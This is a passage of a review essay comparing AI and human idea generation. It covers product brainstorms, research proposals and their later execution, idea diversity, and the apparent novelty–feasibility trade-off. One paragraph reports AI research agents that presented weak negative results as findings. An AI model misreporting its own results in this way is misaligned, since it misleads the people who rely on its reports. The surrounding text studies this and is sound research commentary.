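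*Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* pools 115 results from 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025, and also reports no significant difference between models and people. The models' apparent advantage in originality came from a few studies with very large effects. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed work up to June 2026. In most comparisons, models outscored the average person on divergent-thinking tests (which ask for many different answers) by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, but the best people still did better than the models. Part of the models' advantage came from the number of answers they gave. For that reason, in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), researchers paired each person's list of uses for a brick or a knife with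 a list of the same length from GPT-5-mini.

Pooled figures like these can hide a trade-off. Holzner and colleagues took one score from each experiment, using an overall creativity rating where there was one and an originality or novelty rating otherwise. If a model's ideas are more useful but less novel, the two differences can cancel out in a creativity rating, and a novelty rating doesn't measure usefulness.

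In product tasks, the evidence that models' ideas are useful has held up, except on feasibility. The evidence that individual ideas are conventional has not held up, because results vary with the task, the model and the people it is compared with. The most consistent finding is about sets of ideas.

### Good ideas in a narrow pool

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, returned to the 50-dollar products and measured how similar the ideas in a pool were to one another. They used the cosine between embedding vectors, which is higher for more similar ideas. For example, an insulated mug and a study lamp scored 0.36, and two travel sewing kits scored 0.82. Pairs of student ideas averaged 0.243, and pairs of GPT-4 ideas generated with a plain request averaged 0.377. In one sample of about 1,200 GPT-4 ideas, a collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times.

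Meincke and colleagues tried 35 ways of prompting the model. Asking it to think like Steve Jobs barely helped (0.368), and giving it an article on brainstorming made the pool slightly narrower (0.387). The most successful prompt told the model to list 100 short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then write the descriptions. This brought the average down to 0.255, close to the students' figure, but the prompt ran on a newer version of GPT-4, which may account for some of the gain. When both prompts ran on the newer version, the step-by-step prompt still gave more varied ideas, but its advantage disappeared after about 750 ideas.

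Later models have narrowed the gap without closing it. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo came close to the students' variety, while o3-mini did worse than the original GPT-4 because it kept proposing desk organizers. They also tested ways of widening the pool, with GPT-4o in most cases:

| Pool of 100 ideas | Average similarity (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.227 |
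| Four models from different companies, mixed | 0.237 |
| GPT-4o in the role of randomly chosen students | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o, new solutions to problems that students had picked | 0.261 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.321 |
| Existing ideas after two requests to make them bolder | 0.425 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.548 |

The last row helps explain why a pool can be narrow even if every idea in it is good. In a fresh session the model has no record of its earlier answers, so it keeps returning to its most probable ones. Those may be good products, and a rater who sees one laundry hamper has no reason to mark it down for the 29 others the model has proposed. The student pool came from 50 people with different rooms, hobbies and annoyances. A single student asked for 100 ideas would probably have repeated themselves too, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have found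 the same repetition in a set of 4,000 research ideas, and post-training probably makes it worse.

Repetition matters because a company needs one excellent product and can discard the rest. If each human idea has a 10 percent chance of being excellent, ten unrelated ideas have a 65 percent chance of including an excellent one. If each of a model's ideas has a 20 percent chance, but ten of them amount to only three different products, the chance falls to 49 percent, even though the average idea is better. If the model continues until it has ten different products, the chance rises to 89 percent. Since models generate ideas for almost nothing, producing more of them can partly make up for repetition. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o ideas came steadily closer to the students' ideas as the pool grew from 100 to 1,000, although some student ideas remained far from anything the model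 proposed.

The farther a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it, and raters didn't find it significantly more novel. GPT-4 seems to have concentrated on products with commercial appeal in this contest, which is consistent with its 35 ideas among the 40 that people most wanted to buy. The narrow range of its ideas would be a bigger drawback if many companies asked the same model, or if buyers turned out not to want the kind of product it tends to suggest.

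After two requests to make the ideas bolder, many had gained the same features, especially scents. Each idea may have become less like ordinary products, but the ideas changed in similar ways. Neither Wharton study of diversity had people rate the more varied pools for purchase intent, so it remains unclear whether the varied ideas were as good. Meincke and colleagues note that it is easy to make a pool varied with useless ideas, such as a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart.

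### When people write with a model

Using a model can also lead people to similar ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with the option of getting one or five story ideas from GPT-4. This help made the less creative writers' stories better and more creative, but it also made the stories more alike.

Estimates of the loss of diversity have fallen as studies have accumulated. Holzner and colleagues put it at 0.86 standard deviations, but from only six results. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*. Their conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives an effect of 0.33, which they call small but statistically significant. Holzner and colleagues also found a modest gain of 0.27 in the creativity of people working with AI.

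Most of these experiments compare people who have a chatbot with people working alone. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues at Penn State instead gave everyone a partner. They randomly assigned people to take turns with another person (68 pairs) or with an AI (72 people) on the alternative uses task and on short stories. In an interview with McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, Beaty said that human pairs produced about 10 uses per object and people working with AI about 12. The AI's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words against three. The AI pairs at first appeared more original, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Length could also inflate models' scores in other studies of the alternative uses task that didn't control for it.

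The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, and the gap widened as the work went on. Participants with a human partner also had more varied ideas even when the researchers excluded the partner's contributions, so the chatbot's repetitive suggestions can't account for the whole difference. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged with an AI partner, but calls this only one interpretation.

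## Expert ratings of research proposals

Unlike consumer products, research proposals need specialists to judge them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, to write proposals and to review them without knowing which ones an LLM had written. The LLM's proposals scored higher on novelty and slightly lower on feasibility. Several later papers cite this result as evidence of a trade-off, but the scores of individual proposals support that interpretation much less clearly.

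### The 2024 comparison

Forty-nine of the researchers, mostly PhD students, each wrote one idea within ten days for $300. The writers of the five ideas that reviewers scored highest received another $1,000. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias, improving computer code or measuring how uncertain a model is. The idea had to be a new way of prompting an LLM, like the five-language test of confidence described earlier.

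Si and colleagues matched each human idea with one AI idea on the same topic, so that raters' preferences for certain topics couldn't cause a difference in scores. The writers and the AI system filled in the same template, which ran from a problem statement to a fallback plan. An LLM then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the first author checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words against 900, and Si and colleagues did not adjust the scores for length.

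The first author picked a third set of 49 ideas by hand from the same AI pool, without following the system's ranking. Seventeen ideas were in both AI sets. The 79 reviewers, some of whom had also written an idea, wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. Every idea had two to four reviewers.

Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on five scales, including novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Novelty was how much the proposal differed from work on the topic that had appeared online before July 2024. A 5 meant the differences were too small for a new paper, and a 6 meant they were probably large enough. Feasibility was whether a typical PhD student in computer science could finish the project in one to two months, with plenty of paid access to commercial models but little computing hardware. Expected effectiveness was the reviewer's guess at whether the idea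 would beat existing methods.

### How the system found its ideas

The AI system was an agent, meaning a program that calls a model repeatedly to work through a task. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its June 2024 version. The agent worked in five steps:

1. It searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, until it had up to 120 papers on the topic, and scored them for relevance and interest.
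2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Half the time it saw the titles and abstracts of ten of the papers, and it always saw the titles of its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.
3. It removed any idea whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with an earlier one.
4. It expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals. It dropped about 1 percent of them because a published paper was equivalent, the project needed more labor or hardware than a university lab has, or the plan contradicted itself.
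5. It compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, and ranked them by their wins.

Si and colleagues checked the ranking method on papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference. When shown pairs of papers, one accepted and one rejected, the model picked the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic survived the third step. The number of distinct ideas leveled off as the agent kept writing, so a larger run would mostly have produced more duplicates. The laundry-hamper problem occurred here even though the agent could see what it had already proposed. The count of 200 may be too high, because "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" had a similarity of 0.77 and therefore counted as different ideas, although both ask a model to consider several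 answers at once and derive its uncertainty from them.

### What the reviewers preferred

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's ranking | AI ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher than the human ideas on novelty, a little under half a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored 0.27 points lower on feasibility, which was not a significant difference. The spread of the scores implies a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the true difference could be anything from nearly 0.8 points lower to 0.2 points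 higher. The study was too small to show whether the AI ideas were about as feasible as the human ideas or less feasible by almost as much as they were more novel.

Expected effectiveness, the other half of usefulness, was slightly higher for the AI ideas, but again not significantly. The ideas the first author picked scored higher than the agent's choices on all five scales, including novelty and feasibility. The differences are small, but they suggest that the agent ranked some better ideas too low, and that better selection can improve both novelty and feasibility.

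The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. In a survey afterward, the writers placed them on average in the top 43 percent of the ideas they had worked on, which is close to the median. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of their idea after joining the study. Each writer submitted one idea, while the agent submitted the top 4 to 11 of roughly 200 on each topic. The study therefore compared an AI system's shortlist with typical ideas from junior researchers.

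The reviewers' written comments are clearer evidence of a trade-off than their scores. They complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or left out obvious comparisons. One proposal required further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the agent had been instructed to consider feasibility. Reviewers described human ideas as closer to existing work and common problems in the field. One wrote that a human idea would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work."

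### Correlations within the ratings

The evidence here that more novel ideas tend to be less useful is weak. Si and colleagues report a correlation of −0.073 between novelty and feasibility, which could easily arise by chance with 298 reviews. Novelty and expected effectiveness had a positive correlation of 0.357, so reviewers tended to think that the more novel ideas would work better. However, the same reviewer gave an idea both scores, and a reviewer who liked an idea may have rated it higher on every measure.

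Later papers often drop these qualifications. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) summarizes the finding as "more novel but less feasible", and *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites the study among those in which greater novelty may mean lower feasibility. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) keeps the qualifications, reporting that feasibility was slightly lower and the difference not significant. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues plotted the expert ratings from the same study and concluded, without giving a correlation coefficient, that ideas with higher novelty ratings tend to have lower feasibility ratings. The gap between the human and AI averages would contribute only about −0.015 to the correlation on its own, so it can't have produced much of a trend.

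Two features of such datasets can distort the correlation, and they push it in opposite directions. One is the limited range of the ideas. Si and colleagues restricted the study to prompting because they wanted other researchers to carry out the ideas later, and the agent discarded projects that were too large for a university lab. Bold proposals that would need years of work or a new laboratory never reached the reviewers. If novelty and feasibility have a correlation r among all ideas, and a restriction shrinks the spread of feasibility to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation among the remaining ideas is

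r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. A correlation of −0.5 becomes about −0.28 if the restriction halves the spread. A real trade-off across all of research could therefore look faint among projects that a PhD student can finish in two months.

Selecting ideas by total score has the reverse effect. It can create a negative correlation where none existed, as with the team in the first section that discards weak ideas. Suppose reviewers score ideas from 1 to 5 on novelty and on feasibility, and all 25 combinations are equally common. The correlation is zero, since average feasibility is 3 at every level of novelty. If a committee then keeps only the ideas whose scores add up to at least 7, ten combinations remain.

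| Novelty | Feasibility scores before selection | Average | Feasibility scores after selection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | none | – |

Among the ten ideas that passed the filter, the correlation between novelty and usefulness is −0.5, although the ideas themselves did not change. Accepted papers, funded grants and a system's shortlist have already passed a similar filter, which can produce an apparent trade-off among them.

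How much filtering changes the correlation between novelty and feasibility depends on the criterion used. In the 2024 ratings, the overall score had a correlation of 0.725 with novelty and only 0.097 with feasibility, so the reviewers apparently gave feasibility little weight. If the scores were normally distributed, keeping the top quarter of ideas by overall score would move the correlation between novelty and feasibility only from −0.07 to about −0.16. Keeping the top quarter by the sum of the two scores would move it to about −0.65.

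Both sets of AI ideas in the study were selected from a larger pool, one by the agent's ranking and the other by the first author, so the ratings may already include some of this effect. The agent's ranking probably added little of it, because it barely matched the reviewers' opinions. On a test of the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the ranking agreed with the reviewers 53.3 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

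### How far experts agree

The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half put the same ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time. By the same measure, reviewers judging finished papers with results agreed 66.0 percent of the time in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and 71.9 percent of the time on ICLR 2024 submissions about language models. Si and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of judging an idea before anyone has tried it, and they later had researchers carry out some of the proposals.

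Disagreement on this scale has little effect on the comparison of averages. Each group has more than 100 reviews, so individual quirks mostly cancel out, and the novelty gap is still more than three times its standard error. The disagreement has a much larger effect on correlations across individual ideas. For the 98 ideas that were either human-written or ranked by the agent, Yu and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and correlated the halves' scores, which gave 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. They then estimated the reliability of the average of all an idea's reviews. For feasibility it was 0.219, with a 95 percent interval from −0.17 to 0.47. The interval includes zero, so the feasibility scores may not reflect anything the reviewers perceived in common.

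The standard correction for random disagreement, with reliabilities of 0.262 and 0.123, changes the correlation from −0.073 to about −0.4, which would be a substantial trade-off. But the correction is very fragile. It assumes that a reviewer's error on novelty is unrelated to their error on feasibility. A generous reviewer would raise both scores and hide a trade-off, while one unfamiliar with similar methods might raise novelty and lower feasibility, which would exaggerate it. The reliability of the feasibility scores is also so uncertain that slightly different data would give a very different answer.

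So the near-zero correlation isn't good evidence that the trade-off is absent from research proposals, and it doesn't support the papers that cite the study as evidence of a trade-off. Liu and colleagues' product ideas are stronger evidence of one, because more people rated each idea and the originality ratings were far more reliable. Their ideas also ranged from the ordinary to the physically absurd, while every proposal in the 2024 study was supposed to be a manageable project.

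### What senior scientists find interesting

The reviewers in the 2024 study were mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in one field. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) instead used 110 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a German research organization. Nearly all were natural scientists. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026.

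The SciMuse system uses a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, in which two concepts are linked if they appeared together in at least one of 58 million papers. For each group leader, it chose a second Max Planck researcher as a possible collaborator. It gave GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by both and asked for a "creative and surprising" joint project. For two thirds of the projects, it also supplied a pair of concepts from the network, either chosen at random or predicted to attract many citations. GPT-4 then criticized and revised its suggestions and chose one.

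The group leaders gave 4,451 ratings of how interesting they found the ideas, from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.40. They rated 24.9 percent of the ideas at 4 or 5 and 36.7 percent at 1, the most common rating. Giving GPT-4 concept pairs did not help, as the ideas it wrote from paper titles alone averaged 2.41, against 2.45 with random pairs and 2.35 with pairs predicted to be highly cited.

In a small comparison, seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas from the same kind of material, with ten minutes per idea and no internet access. Six group leaders in physics-related fields, who did not know each idea's source, rated 29.1 percent of the students' ideas at 4 or 5, compared with 25.0 percent of GPT-4's and 32.5 percent of GPT-5.2's. These differences are too small to rank the three sources. The conditions also favored the models, which could draw on everything they had learned in training.

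Interest differs from both novelty and usefulness. Gu and Krenn treat it as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought, and they point out that an idea can be interesting but impractical, or novel but too obscure to engage anyone. Their data still bear on how far a model should depart from familiar ideas. Interest fell as the proposed collaborator's field got farther from the group leader's own (correlation −0.22). It was also lower when the group leader's concept already had many links in the network (correlation −0.17).

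However, group leaders may simply prefer ideas in their own subject. Each idea had one rater, who was also one of the two researchers whose distance from each other Gu and Krenn measured. Gu and Krenn therefore cannot separate a dislike of remote combinations from a preference for familiar subjects. With only one rating per idea, nobody can calculate how often two group leaders would have agreed.

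### What kinds of ideas models propose

Reviewers who see only a few proposals can't tell whether a model always makes the same sort of suggestion. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) investigates this using 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. An LLM extracted each paper's central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine models from five developers then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, so each human idea could be compared with one from every model.

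Another LLM sorted the ideas into seven kinds of motivation, such as an unexplained result or a missing piece of evidence, and seven kinds of method, such as a formal derivation or a new tool. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them.

The models proposed connecting existing work far more often than people did. Of the human ideas, 12.1 percent started from the observation that some bodies of work were disconnected, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the ideas from each model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1 percent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of the models'. Chen and colleagues also measured how evenly each source spread its ideas over the seven kinds of motivation, from 0 (all ideas of one kind) to 1 (all kinds equally common). The human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' between 0.550 and 0.758.

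An LLM summarized each idea in one sentence. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2 percent of the ideas from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and for 2.35 percent of the human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as these models to propose replacing something, usually one specific component or assumption. Given the same earlier papers, the two models also produced ideas that resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

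Two techniques that nobody has combined are easy to find, and combining them is new to the literature even when the move is routine for the model, which may help explain why reviewers find AI proposals novel. The human papers more often depended on noticing a fault in one particular method. Such a fault may be harder to spot from a few abstracts, although giving Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash summaries of the full papers moved their ideas slightly farther from the human pattern. Letting both models reason at length before answering had the same effect, and the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that started from a disconnection rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent.

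The instructions may have encouraged some of the models' preference for combining papers. Chen and colleagues asked the models to find gaps across a set of papers, which invites an answer that joins them, but they report that other wordings gave the same preference. The human authors also had more to work with than a list of abstracts, including failed experiments and conversations with colleagues.

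The human ideas also came only from papers that had passed peer review, and an LLM reconstructed them from the finished text. The comparison therefore left out any vague plans to combine two methods that the same researchers had abandoned or reviewers had rejected, but it included all of the models' first attempts.

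## What happens when research ideas are carried out

Reviewers in the 2024 comparison by Si, Yang and Hashimoto judged only written proposals. The three then paid other researchers to carry out 43 of the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* reports that, once the work was done, the AI ideas had lost their lead on both novelty and effectiveness.

### Forty-three finished projects

Sixty-six researchers signed up, and 43 finished. Each chose their preferred topics from the seven in the earlier study. They then received, at random, an idea from either a human expert or the agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. Nineteen people worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas, for about 100 hours each. They could change details of the experiments but not the method, and they submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and could develop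 the project into their own publication, which several did.

Then 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, again without knowing the source of the idea. They found that the papers in both groups followed the original ideas about equally closely, and they rated the code equally good. Careless work on the AI ideas therefore probably doesn't explain the results, although people spent fewer hours on them (94 on average, against 113 for the human ideas).

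| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.9 points for effectiveness and 1.0 for novelty, while the human ideas' scores barely changed, but neither group did well. Both ended up with effectiveness scores between 3, which means that a method mostly just matched existing ones, and 5, which means mixed results. Both also had overall averages in the range that the review form describes as rejection from a major conference.

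When each of the 181 reviews is treated as a separate data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher than the AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall, but not on novelty. None of these differences is significant when the reviews are averaged so that each project is one data point. The second analysis is safer because the four or five reviews of a project all assess the same paper, so they aren't independent. Si, Yang and Hashimoto preregistered the prediction that the final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that 43 projects were too few to confirm it.

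The difference between how far the AI and human ideas' scores fell is significant on all four measures, even with one data point per project. For effectiveness, the AI ideas' scores fell 1.83 points further, because they led by 1.17 as proposals and trailed by 0.66 as projects. For novelty, more than four fifths of the difference comes from their lead as proposals. So the study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but much weaker evidence that they turned out worse than the human ideas.

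### What the reviewers saw only afterward

The researchers made about three changes per project to both human and AI ideas, mostly to datasets, models, measures and prompt wording. Some AI plans needed larger changes. One called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and six of the 24 called for large evaluations by human experts or native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. Leaving out these six projects made no real difference to the gap, so the impractical evaluations explain only a small part of it.

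Reviewers of the proposals often gave a high score on the condition that the method would work, and few looked closely at the design of the experiments. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results. They complained that a method hardly improved on a simple prompt, that the paper compared it only with weak alternatives, that it used different measures from other work on the problem, or that it cost too much to run.

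The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't change what other people have already published. It may be partly because a proposal can describe a method under an impressive name, while a finished paper has to give the actual prompts. "Empathetic Cascading Networks" sounds original, but one reviewer of the finished project compared it with a basic prompt asking for empathy and found little improvement. The review form also asked whether an idea "brings fresh insights", and a method that fails is likely to bring fewer of them. Across the projects, changes in novelty scores correlated with changes in effectiveness scores (0.43) and more strongly with changes in excitement scores (0.74), so disappointment with the results may also have lowered the novelty scores. The second group of reviewers also compared the ideas with everything published before December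 2024, five months later than the cutoff for the proposals. But the later cutoff also applied to the human ideas, and their novelty scores didn't fall.

### A trade-off or an overestimate

The finished projects based on AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ones on both novelty and effectiveness. A trade-off should have made them more novel and less effective, so the group-level results look more like a sign that the AI ideas' novelty and usefulness were both overestimated on paper. In the reviews of finished projects, novelty and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.29, though here too the same reviewer gave both scores.

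A better test would compare a proposal's novelty score with the effectiveness score that different reviewers later gave the finished project. Si, Yang and Hashimoto instead report how well each proposal score predicted the same score for the finished project. For the AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.02 for novelty. For the human ideas, it was 0.02 for effectiveness and −0.08 for novelty. With 24 AI ideas, a correlation of 0.17 could easily reflect a true value anywhere between −0.25 and 0.54, so the proposal scores may have carried some information. Still, it's hard to use them as evidence about a trade-off. A link between novelty and expected effectiveness in proposals mostly describes what reviewers expect.

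*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports a small test of how text alone can mislead. The test paired research ideas that their authors had carried out with untested rewrites. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite.

Luck probably exaggerated the fall in effectiveness. As proposals, the 24 AI ideas in the execution study averaged 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all 49. Since reviewers agreed so little about proposals, much of the difference was likely noise, and new reviewers would probably have scored both groups closer to the overall averages. That could account for as much as 0.8 of the 1.83 points. It can't explain the change in novelty, because both groups' novelty scores started close to the averages of the larger study.

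None of this rules out a trade-off with feasibility, which the reviewers of the finished projects didn't score. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", one of the AI ideas, shows how such a trade-off can work. Its plan to have native speakers judge the model's answers was a major reason reviewers of the proposal found it exciting. But that plan was too expensive to carry out, and a reviewer of the finished project criticized the paper for having no human evaluation.

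The study covers one model from 2024 and 43 projects, all of them research on prompting. Its researchers also had to keep each method as written, whereas scientists usually revise a method when the first results disappoint. This rule was necessary for a fair test of the original ideas, but it may have hurt ideas that needed only one round of revision to work.

### Agents that carry out the work

Later studies have mostly used newer models and had agents run the experiments, so they can test hundreds of ideas. But a bad result can come from either a bad idea or an agent that tested a good idea badly.

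*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mainly found the second problem. The study gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' versions. They rated one 3 out of 4 for originality and 2 for quality, rated the other 2 and 1, and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. A different agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written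 the papers, but the ideas don't seem to have been the main weakness.

Agents can usually complete the task when they only have to improve a number. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had three models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families propose changes to two programs that train language models, and an automatic system ran each change. An LLM judge sorted the ideas into those that only adjusted existing settings and those that needed new code. Across the six combinations of model and program, the adjustments did better on average in five, but the best single result came from an idea with new code in four, with one tie. In one comparison, for example, both kinds of idea from GPT-5 averaged about 45 percent accuracy, below the unmodified program's 48 percent, but its best adjustment reached 50 percent and its best idea with new code reached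 60 percent.

That pattern is close to what people often mean by the trade-off, since the bolder ideas are usually worse and occasionally much better. The evidence is limited because GPT-5 wrote 19 times as many ideas with new code as adjustments on that task, so the ideas with new code had far more chances to produce a high score. New code also needn't be new to the literature, and the study didn't assess novelty. Most ideas failed, as they did in the 43 projects. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes testing about ten ideas for each starting paper to find one that worked.

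### Choosing experiments

The model in the gap study had to write a whole plan without seeing any results. Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to try next, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures that skill separately. A model describes experiments in words, a fixed coding agent runs them on a single GPU, and the model reads the report and designs the next experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret so that models can't train on them. In an unused example they published, the task is to pick 500 million tokens from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text as well as possible.

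Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits without AI help, with at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. A model's multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores, divided by the time the model took. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, which came out later in 2024 than the model in the gap study, had a multiplier of 0.07. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

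This is strong evidence that models have improved at finding out what works, so the weak results of a 2024 model's ideas may be a poor guide to the ideas of current models. But the newer models were tested in a more favorable setting, where they could change course after every result.

It says much less about novelty, because a well-chosen series of familiar experiments can earn a high multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this directly. They had another Claude model, with access to the web, sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from the published literature:

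- **Tuned** submissions followed an existing recipe.
- **Composed** ones combined published parts in a combination that no one had published.
- **Modified** ones changed the structure of at least one part.
- **Invented** ones contained a part that didn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts invented nothing either, as their submissions were 20 percent tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. The lack of invention may therefore not mean that the models are unoriginal, since forty hours on a problem with a clear score may not require invention.

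The same labels are also evidence against the idea that novelty lowers performance. Among attempts with a multiplier below 0.5, most submissions were tuned, and above that level most were composed. Modified submissions also became more common as the multiplier rose. Newer models both score higher and combine more, so this may only mean that better models are better at both. At least in this range, from copying a recipe to altering part of one, departing from the literature wasn't associated with worse results.

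The problems were also easier than most new research because they came with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. Truly new ideas are the least likely to come with a ready-made measure of success.

### When the model also picks the question

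TasteVal gives models the problem, so it can't show whether they choose good problems. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six recent models seven NLP papers from August and September 2026 and asked them for small experiments inspired by the papers. Before each experiment was run, the model that proposed it set a threshold that the result had to pass. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the models had ranked last.

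LLM judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but few of these were adventurous. About two thirds extended the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims and 5 percent pursued a direction that the paper only hinted at. For one paper, the four larger models each attempted the task twice, and all eight attempts began by checking the same argument in the same way.

Kanke counted 126 experiments as non-obvious extensions of the paper. Of these, 73 (58 percent) were also sound, valuable and new, compared with about 42 percent of the rest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote two thirds of the 126 and also did well in general, so the higher rate may be due more to those models than to the experiments being non-obvious. Kanke concludes only that non-obvious experiments were good at least as often as the others.

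The non-obvious experiments passed their thresholds less often, but pass rates also depend on how strict the thresholds are, so this is not clear evidence of a trade-off between novelty and effectiveness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the cautious end of the margin of error to pass the threshold, while the other models mostly required only the average to pass. Their sound experiments passed 25 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, four attempts ran nearly the same experiment, and the judges read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three attempts required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Among sound experiments that missed their thresholds, half still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

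The models favored safer experiments in their own rankings. Their first choice passed its threshold 47 percent of the time and their last choice 29 percent. Other models that ranked the same experiments after reading only the paper and the plans put a non-obvious one first less often than random selection would have. A system that can run only its top choice might therefore do conventional work even if its list contains something better.

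Kanke used no human judges and had no human proposals for comparison. Two of the three models that judged the results had also written some of the experiments. Kanke counted an experiment as "non-obvious" if at least two of three language models estimated that few researchers out of ten would suggest it, but didn't ask any researchers.

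## Automatic scoring of novelty and usefulness, and its errors

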